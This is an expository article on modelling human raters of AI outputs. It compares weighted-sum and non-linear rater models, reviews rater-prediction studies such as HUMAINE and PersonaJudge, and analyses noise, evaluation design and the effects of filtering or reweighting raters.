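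The ratings follow a product, 30 + (first score − 6) × (4 − second score). But fitting a multiplicative model the usual way, by taking logarithms, gives a correlation of only 0.899, because that method assumes the cues have their zero points at 0, and in this product they are at 6 and 4. An analyst who chose the model with the higher correlation would wrongly pick the weighted sum.

Birnbaum's second set leads to the opposite mistake. The two cues take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling of either cue adds one point to the rating of a job, so the effects add, with diminishing returns. The weighted sum of the raw cues correlates 0.933 with these ratings and the multiplicative model 0.998, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the cues interact. Birnbaum thought such cases would be common for cues that people see as numbers, such as incomes. The length of an AI answer could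 behave the same way if going from 50 words to 100 matters as much to a rater as going from 200 to 400.

Anderson and Shanteau developed the criticism in *Weak Inference with Linear Models* (1977). As a remedy, Birnbaum recommends Anderson's "functional measurement", which tests departures from a model instead of its overall fit. The researcher combines every level of one cue with every level of another, collects judgements of all the combinations, and plots them against the first cue, with a separate line for each level of the second. Parallel lines mean that the cues' effects add, even if the lines are curved, whereas lines that spread apart or cross mean that they don't. Unlike regression, this method estimates the scale of the cues from the judgements, so the analyst doesn't need to know it in advance.

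Goldberg suggested comparing more models instead. One of his five models uses the logarithms of the cues and would have fitted Birnbaum's second set perfectly, but none of the five would have identified the first.

Even functional measurement leaves some doubt when the lines are not parallel but do not cross. A rater who has given 90 to a good answer has only 10 points left for an excellent one, so the lines may converge near the top of the scale even if the rater's underlying valuation is additive. Stretching the top of the scale could make these lines parallel. Birnbaum notes that no additive model can reproduce the order of the ratings in his first set, where the lines cross, so a crossing is much stronger evidence of an interaction.

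### The reply from process tracing

In *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (1979), Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz defended using both kinds of model. Process tracing reconstructs a judgement step by step, often from what people say while they think aloud. Benjamin Kleinmuntz had recorded clinicians thinking aloud and turned their accounts into a computer program with branching rules. Such a program doesn't look like a weighted sum, but the paper argued that a regression and a set of branching rules can describe the same process at different levels of detail.

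In an invented example, a rater first checks whether an answer is accurate. If it is, the rater gives 4 if it is also clear and 3 if it isn't. If the answer is inaccurate, the rater gives 2 if it is clear and 1 if it isn't. The rater never adds anything, but the scores equal 1 + 2 × accurate + 1 × clear, where each term is 1 if true and 0 if false. If the rater instead stopped reading inaccurate answers and gave them all 1, no weighted sum would fit perfectly, but the best one would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the scores if the four kinds of answer were equally common.

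In Larcker's study, 31 people decided whether to buy each of 45 stocks, each described by six cues. For each person, the researchers fitted a linear model and wrote a step-by-step account of the decisions, based on what the person said afterwards. The step-by-step accounts reproduced the decisions better than the linear models did. The two methods gave related estimates of each cue's importance, and the linear models were generally reliable.

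That result partly supports both sides, because a weighted sum can identify which qualities matter to a rater while missing how the rater combines them. The sum may be enough to summarize a rater's priorities, but the veto example shows why it may be a poor basis for training.

### Predicting individual choices with flexible models

If raters of AI outputs follow complicated rules, a flexible model should predict their choices much better than a weighted sum. Two recent studies are relevant to this prediction, although neither included a separate linear model for each rater.

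Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in whether software can predict their choices. In HUMAINE, people talk to two unnamed language models about whatever they like, compare them on four dimensions (including trust and communication style), and then pick an overall winner. The data include 50,769 votes with a clear winner, cast by 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States.

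Prolific measured length, structure, flattery and other features of each conversation, added a language model's quality scores, and used them to predict which answer the person would pick. The predictions were right about 66 per cent of the time. Tuning the model changed this by less than half a point. Several more flexible approaches did little better or made things worse:

| Approach | Result |
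|---|---|
| Embeddings of the text | About 59% accuracy |
| A language model that reads both conversations, including a version given the rater's past reasoning | A change of about 1 point |
| Separate models for hidden classes of rater | No gain |
| Features proposed by a language model after seeing people's choices | 1.4 points worse |

The last result is a reason for caution about the language model's explanations. Its reasons for the choices it was shown sounded confident, but the proposed features didn't help predict those choices when Prolific had the features scored again without revealing the choices.

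The failure of these methods doesn't mean that raters follow weighted sums. Prolific's data contain only about two decisive votes per person, far too few to learn an individual's rule, whatever its form. The methods may also all lack the same information. Prolific suggests that close choices may depend on whether an answer suited the person's own situation, which is hard to judge from outside the conversation.

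The limit may not be 66 per cent either. Prolific hasn't yet run a retest and acknowledges that the remaining choices could reflect noise or stable preferences that it can't measure. By the reasoning applied earlier to the 68 per cent agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, if people repeated more than 66 per cent of their HUMAINE choices, there would certainly be room for a better model of individuals. If they repeated 55 per cent, a model that was right 66 per cent of the time would have reached the limit. Between those figures, whether a better model is possible depends on how consistency varies from pair to pair.

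Prolific also takes the ratings themselves as evidence for a ceiling, because a single factor explains 65 per cent of the variance in people's five answers. The match with 66 per cent accuracy is probably a coincidence, since a share of variance and a share of correct predictions are different quantities. If a rating shared 65 per cent of its variance with the factor and both were normally distributed, a predictor that recovered the factor perfectly would get the direction of the rating right about 80 per cent of the time.

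HUMAINE provides some evidence that weights change with the prompt. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes by how the four dimensions compared with the overall choice. In about 42 per cent, raters preferred the winner on nearly all the dimensions. In 41 per cent, they preferred it on only some and rated the rest as ties. In the remaining 17 per cent, they preferred the loser on at least one dimension. Votes in which trust conflicted with the overall choice were concentrated in topics such as health, law and religion, while votes that depended on sources were concentrated in coding and technical questions.

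However, a fixed weighted sum would also produce such conflicts. A person who prefers one answer's style and the other's accuracy has to trade them off, and the answers may differ more in trustworthiness on medical questions than on others. To show that the weights change, an analyst would have to estimate them separately for each topic.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026, SIGDIAL) collected far more judgements from each person. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgements, half about which of two replies was more helpful and half about which was more harmless. Each person judged 100 pairs per task and could choose either reply or stay neutral. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their screen and explained their reasoning.

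The researchers then gave a language model between one and eight of a person's judgements as examples and asked it to predict that person's verdict on 60 other pairs. Some versions also included the person's explanations, or a record of clicks and reading times. The averages below cover four language models and four numbers of examples:

| Information about the person | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
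|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and clicks | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements, clicks and explanations | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Judgements and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The best overall version used eight judgements with explanations and gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness over the same language model without examples. These gains are probably overstated, because He and colleagues chose this version from 64 combinations using the same 60 pairs per person that they used to report its accuracy.

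Examples from the person being predicted helped more than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the much simpler method of always predicting a person's most common verdict did about as well as PersonaJudge. It was 1.9 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

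When a person disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge predicted their verdict correctly 36 to 37 per cent of the time. A method that always predicts the majority verdict would get all of these cases wrong, but picking one of the three verdicts at random would be right a third of the time, so PersonaJudge's advantage over random guessing is small.

PersonaJudge therefore gives little evidence of complicated personal rules that a language model can pick up from a few examples. It doesn't rule them out, because eight examples are few and, without a retest, nobody knows how predictable each person's judgements were. A fairer test of linearity would fit a weighted sum to all 40 judgements that the researchers set aside per person as possible examples, and compare it with a flexible model that used the same 40.

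Both studies found a more stable difference between people in how readily they commit to a choice. Among the ten people who did both PersonaJudge tasks, the share of neutral verdicts correlated 0.73 between the tasks, though the small sample makes that figure uncertain. In HUMAINE, using a person's history to predict whether they would declare a tie raised the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70.

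A weighted sum can account for this difference with one extra number per person: the margin by which one answer's sum must exceed the other's before that person picks it. If two answers differ by 5 points, someone with a margin of 3 picks the higher-scoring answer and someone with a margin of 10 stays neutral, even if their weights are identical. An analyst who leaves out the margin might mistake a cautious rater for one with unusual tastes.

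### A sequence of checks

The simplest check is to plot the rater model's residuals against each cue and look for a pattern. Diminishing returns produce an arch. In Birnbaum's job ratings, the average residuals at the five levels of either cue are −0.74, 0.02, 0.53, 0.57 and −0.37, so the straight line predicts ratings that are too high at both ends. Replacing the cue with its logarithm removes the arch.

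Plots of residuals against one cue at a time can miss a veto completely. In the invented veto example, the residuals average zero at every level of quality, and also among both wrong and correct answers. The pattern appears only when the analyst plots the wrong answers separately, with residuals that fall from +1.8 at the lowest quality to −1.8 at the highest. Separate plots for different types of prompt can also reveal weights that change between them.

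The analyst next tests a few interactions chosen in advance. Ten cues form 45 pairs, and if the analyst tested all of them at the usual 5 per cent level, about two would look significant by chance even for a rater with a purely linear rule. Good candidates are combinations where a wrong prediction would do harm, such as a serious error in a polished answer.

The analyst should also make sure that the sample includes every combination of polish and correctness. If one answer in ten is wrong, a random batch of 40 has a 45 per cent chance of containing no wrong answer with the highest level of polish. A planned set could contain ten answers of each kind: polished and correct, polished and wrong, plain and correct, and plain and wrong. For a rater who vetoes wrong answers, polish would add 3 points to correct answers (from 2 to 5) and nothing to wrong ones, whereas a weighted sum implies the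 same gain for both. Even if noise reduced the rater's retest reliability to 0.70, the standard error of that 3-point difference in gains would be only about 0.6.

Specialists should confirm which answers contain errors. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators overlook mistakes in assertive answers, so a rater who gives every error they notice the same penalty could seem to apply a different rule to those answers.

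The analyst can compare the weighted sum with a flexible model, such as a decision tree, on answers not used to fit either model. Both models should use the same cues and the same judgements. If the flexible model is given the full text while the weighted sum gets only five cues, it may predict better because the cues omit something, not because the rater combines them non-linearly. Running the flexible model once on the cues and once on the text helps to separate these explanations.

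A similar comparison can show whether what the weighted sum misses is specific to the individual rater. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* has a suitable design. It compares an automatic judge given only the scoring rubric with one also given past scores from several experts and one given the past scores of the expert it is meant to predict. Adding a weighted sum fitted to each expert would show how much a flexible model gains by going beyond linear weights.

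If the rater has given only a few dozen judgements, a flexible model may predict no better than the weighted sum even when the sum is inadequate, because a flexible model needs more data than a regression does. Average accuracy can also hide large errors on the cases that matter. In the veto example, the weighted sum's typical error is 0.4 points, but its error on polished wrong answers is 1.8. The analyst should report the error on such answers separately.

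If the rater has rated some outputs more than once, the last check is to compare R_s with its ceiling, the square root of the retest reliability. A large gap, like the one for Hoffman's second judge, means the equation leaves out something stable in the rater's judgments, and the analyst should re-examine the cues and interactions.

A small gap between R_s and its ceiling is weak evidence that a weighted sum is adequate. Suppose the veto rater's reliability is 0.70, which puts the ceiling at 0.84, and R_s is 0.80. The veto then accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation in the scores. Even with 100 repeated answers, the reliability is so uncertain that the estimate of this stable share could be anywhere from zero to 15 per cent. The rater model would pass the check while still ranking a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one.

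## Re-analyses of whole evaluations

An evaluation combines many people's judgements into one result, such as a 4-point lead for one system over another. Differences between raters can distort that result or cancel out, depending on the kind of difference and on which raters scored which answers.

### Three kinds of noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should ideally be identical. They distinguish three kinds:

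| Kind | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | The raters' average scores | One rater averages 50 and another averages 70 on the same answers |
| Stable pattern noise | How each rater responds to particular answers | One rater always scores lists higher and another always scores prose higher |
| Occasion noise | One rater's scores for the same answer | A rater gives an answer 70 on Monday and 55 on Friday |

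Level noise is the spread in how severe the raters are. Stable pattern noise comes from differences in the raters' weights and stable remainders. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects actual performance, and that the rest is level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to doctors who plan radiotherapy, gives its two main equations:

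mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error. Pattern noise consists of stable pattern noise and occasion noise, and its square is the sum of their squares. Suppose level noise is 12 points, stable pattern noise is 9 and occasion noise is 8. The squares add up to 289, so system noise is 17 points. Eliminating occasion noise would reduce system noise only to 15.

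Calling a difference "noise" assumes that the raters ought to agree, which is reasonable when they are checking facts. But if one person wants short answers and another wants long ones, their difference appears in the equations as pattern noise even though neither is mistaken.

Level noise can be large in evaluations of AI systems. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), one person's average score for audio clarity was 3.66 and another's was 4.78.

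Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measured how much noise affects the results of an evaluation. They collected new labels for two tests of common sense, one in a laboratory and the other from online workers, who judged whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible. Noise in the labels changed ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4 per cent and, in some cases, estimates of human performance by almost 10 per cent.

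Their figures for pattern noise are harder to interpret. They first define it as the standard deviation of the items' average labels. They point out that this gives 0.49 when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 aren't, so they propose a second measure, the standard deviation of the items' own standard deviations. This is zero when everyone agrees, but also when the raters split evenly on every item. A measure that avoids both problems is the variation left after subtracting each rater's average and each item's average from the scores.

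### What averaging removes

Averaging the scores of several raters reduces all three kinds of noise if the raters' errors are independent. If system noise is 17 points, averaging four raters reduces it to 8.5. Averaging four scores from the same rater reduces only occasion noise, so 15.5 points of system noise remain.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that the raters share. Suppose every rater scores assertive answers 5 points too high, and an assertive system is really 3 points worse than the system it is compared with. The evaluation will tend to put the assertive system 2 points ahead, and adding raters will make the wrong result look more certain. This is plausible, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in assertive texts.

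Agreement between raters doesn't rule out such a bias either, just as one rater's reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends design changes for biases that an analyst can anticipate, but such changes don't work for errors that nobody has noticed. For example, if raters favour whichever answer they see first, randomising the order turns this bias into noise, which averaging can reduce.

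### More raters or more items

As an invented example, suppose ten raters score two systems' answers to the same 50 prompts, so that each rater gives 100 scores. Some raters consistently favour one system's style, which produces a rater-by-system variance of 16 for each system. The residual variance, which includes occasion noise, is 400.

Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the error in one system's average score. To compare two systems on a fixed set of prompts, the analyst drops the formula's term for the choice of prompts and doubles the rest, because both averages contain error:

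standard error of the difference = √[2 × (rater-by-system variance ÷ raters + residual variance ÷ (raters × items))]

In this example it is √[2 × (16 ÷ 10 + 400 ÷ 500)], or about 2.2 points. A 4-point lead would therefore fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table shows how other designs would change the error:

| Design | Total scores | Standard error of the difference |
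|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, 50 items | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 10 raters, 100 items | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 20 raters, 50 items | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 50 raters, each scoring 10 of the 50 items | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 raters for one system and 10 others for its rival, 50 items | 1,000 | 5.3 |

Doubling the raters helps more than doubling the items because it reduces both terms. Extra items reduce only the residual term, so with ten raters the error cannot fall below 1.8 points, however many items they score.

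In the last design, different people score the two systems, so level noise no longer cancels out. The figure of 5.3 assumes that the variance in severity is about 116, as Raj estimated for PRISM. Having the same people score both systems matters far more here than doubling any quantity in the design.

The advantage of extra raters also depends on treating the 50 prompts as fixed. If they are a sample from a much wider range of requests, a different sample might favour the other system. If the two systems' strengths vary from prompt to prompt with a variance of 100, the standard error is 3.0 points. Doubling the prompts reduces it to 2.4 and doubling the raters reduces it to 2.5, so extra prompts become slightly more useful than extra raters.

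The best design for comparing systems may be a poor one for modelling raters. Spreading 1,000 scores over 50 people reduces the error from 2.2 to 1.5 points without requiring more scores, but it leaves only 20 scores per person, too few to estimate anyone's weights well. An evaluator who wants to do both could use many raters and ask a few of them for a hundred or more judgements, including repeats.

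### Simulations that keep track of raters

Few evaluations report the variances that the formula needs. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used simulations based on real ratings instead. They call their bootstrap method multi-level because it resamples both items and raters.

They used three datasets that identify each rater. In DICES, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The Toxicity dataset has about 107,600 social media comments, which people judged in batches of 20. D3code has 4,554 texts that people from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.

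For each simulated evaluation, the researchers drew items and raters at random to make a reference set of human labels. They then created two artificial systems. The better system copied the labels of a new draw of raters for the same items. The worse system did the same, but a fixed share of its labels were randomly altered. They tested whether the evaluation could detect that the better system matched the reference more closely.

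Some simulations kept each rater's labels together across items, so that a harsh rater was harsh on all of them. Others drew raters separately for each item, as if one person's judgements of different items were unrelated. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a significant result when 30 per cent of the worse system's labels were altered, with the number of raters per item in brackets:

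| Dataset | Same raters across items? | Scoring against the majority label | Scoring against the full distribution of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES | No | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| Toxicity | Yes, within batches | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity | No | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| D3code | No | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |

Treating a person's judgements as unrelated makes an evaluation look more precise than it is. On Toxicity, keeping each rater's ratings together increased the number of ratings needed for majority scoring from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the number stayed at 5,000, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When only 20 per cent of the labels were altered and raters stayed the same across items, majority scoring on DICES did not detect the difference even with 50,000 ratings. Scoring against the full distribution needed 2,500 ratings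 to detect it, from 100 raters on each of 25 items.

Pandita and colleagues advise using more raters per item than the usual three to five, and measures that compare the whole distribution of labels, but they don't recommend a single number of raters or items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presented an earlier framework from the same group for balancing raters against items. The group's earlier work had found that no more than 1,000 ratings were needed when each item had more than ten raters, but it treated each person's judgements as independent.

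The numbers in the table aren't good targets for other evaluations. The best result often came from 100 raters per item, the most that Pandita and colleagues tried, so more raters might have done even better. The entries with one rater per item may reflect a shortage of raters in the Toxicity data, because DICES produced similar results when it was reduced to five raters. The artificial systems also predict human labels, as a safety filter does, and differ only by random errors, whereas two chatbots differ in more systematic ways. An evaluator comparing chatbots would do better to run a small pilot, estimate the variances and use the formula.

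### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Another way to change an evaluation's result is to exclude some of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this with the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They defined a rater's inconsistency without using repeated ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a harm theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

The themes include child harm and privacy. A rater who gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme has a ratio well below 1.

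The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, with a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed this verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

They also say that filtering shifts the average rating by more than 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters were kept and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones were. Out of PluriHarms's 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3 per cent. The figure may combine the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7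 per cent, or it may refer to a smaller set of prompts.

Removing half the raters at random would probably change some verdicts, because PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts. Repeating the simulation with random halves would show how many of the changes are due to inconsistency.

Even if all the changes were due to inconsistency, the new verdicts wouldn't necessarily be better. The ratio is roughly 1 − R_s² for a rater model whose only cues are the themes, so it has the same ambiguity as any low R_s. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt that mentions explosives, while another gives 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions and 10 to a question about bomb disposal. The first looks more consistent, but the second is drawing a sensible distinction and could have perfect retest reliability. The prompts in PluriHarms are meant to vary in how harmful they are, so careful raters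 should give different scores within a theme.

Severity may also explain many of the reversals. If the remaining raters are harsher, borderline prompts will cross the cut-off of 50 even if both groups rank the prompts identically. Ghafouri and colleagues describe inconsistency as biased towards permissive verdicts, but without a criterion for correct verdicts, the data equally support the conclusion that the consistent raters are too harsh. The paper does not establish whether filtering would improve a reward model. To test whether it improves the verdicts, an analyst could have specialists judge the prompts whose verdicts changed and retest the raters to identify the noisy ones.

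### Four uses of rater models

A rater model can help an analyst adjust people's scores, give some people more weight, remove people or replace their judgements with predictions. Any of these can change which system wins. Suppose nine of ten raters score system B 4 points higher than system A because B's answers are more polished. The tenth scores B 40 points lower than A because many of B's answers contain dangerous advice that the others overlooked. The tenth rater's model has no cue for dangerous advice, so it predicts a score for B only 10 points lower. The other nine raters' models correctly predict their 4-point preference for B.

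| Treatment of the scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | A leads by 0.4 |
| Adjust every rater for severity | A leads by 0.4 |
| Give the tenth rater half weight | B leads by 1.7 |
| Remove the tenth rater | B leads by 4.0 |
| Replace all scores with linear predictions | B leads by 2.6 |

Adjusting for severity is useful when different people have scored different systems. In the earlier calculation, a perfect adjustment would reduce the standard error from 5.3 points to 2.2. The adjustment doesn't change the comparison when everyone has scored both systems. It is riskiest when a decision depends on an absolute cut-off, such as whether an answer is safe to release. A specialist may be stricter than other raters because they notice more errors, and the adjustment would cancel that justified strictness. Adjusting for use of the scale is riskier still. If the tenth rater's scores were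 twice as spread out as everyone else's, giving all raters the same spread would halve that rater's 40-point gap and put B ahead by 1.6 points.

When raters share a scoring rule but differ in noise, weighting them by reliability gives a less noisy average. If two such raters have noise variances of 100 and 400, their plain average has a noise variance of 125. Giving the steadier rater four times the weight reduces the variance to 80. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest something similar for training reward models, with a reliability score that could combine consistency over time, across wordings and across presentation orders.

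But if the raters want different things, weighting changes whose preferences the evaluation represents. Weights based on R_s would favour people with simple rules over people who veto dangerous answers. Weights based on agreement with the majority would penalise anyone with an unusual view, including an expert. Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn in *Beyond Consensus* that majority voting can be a problem on complex tasks because the experts may be outnumbered.

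Removing a rater makes sense when they answer at random. If nine people see a 4-point difference and the tenth sees none, the average falls to 3.6, and removing the tenth brings it back to 4. But removal also erases a legitimate minority's views. Checking the demographic balance of the remaining raters might not reveal the loss. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the variation in inconsistency, so a filter could remove people who judge in a particular way without removing any recognisable social group.

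An alternative is to look for groups of raters before deciding that anyone is an outlier. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026) sorts people who rated texts for racism into clusters with similar perspectives. It estimates a separate severity scale for each cluster and how strongly each rater's scores follow that scale. A minority view can therefore have its own scale, but only if several raters share it, because one dissenter's scores are hard to tell from noise.

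Replacing judgements with predictions removes occasion noise and lets the analyst estimate how a person would have scored answers they never saw. But the predictions also omit the stable remainder, including the tenth rater's objection to dangerous advice. The gain is also smaller when an evaluation already averages many raters. Goldberg's model of the 29 clinicians' average was slightly less accurate than the average itself. In the example with ten raters and 50 items, removing all the residual variance would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.8, whereas recruiting ten more raters would reduce it to 1.5.

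Some evaluators replace human raters with a language model instead of a regression, then check whether its scores are close to the human average. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* reports that, on many dimensions, its automated judge's scores were closer to the human average than the raters' scores were to one another. A judge whose severity was near the middle of the raters' range would have this advantage even if it were no better than they were at hearing faults. For example, the two raters who averaged 3.66 and 4.78 for audio clarity differ by 1.12 points, but a judge that averaged 4.22 would differ from each by 0.56.

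An analyst who applies any of these treatments can report the result with and without it. If the winner changes, specialists should review the answers that caused the change. In the ten-rater example, they could check whether the advice was dangerous. If it was, the other nine raters all missed the danger, and the tenth rater's scores should stay in. If the advice was safe, the tenth rater was mistaken and B probably deserved to win.
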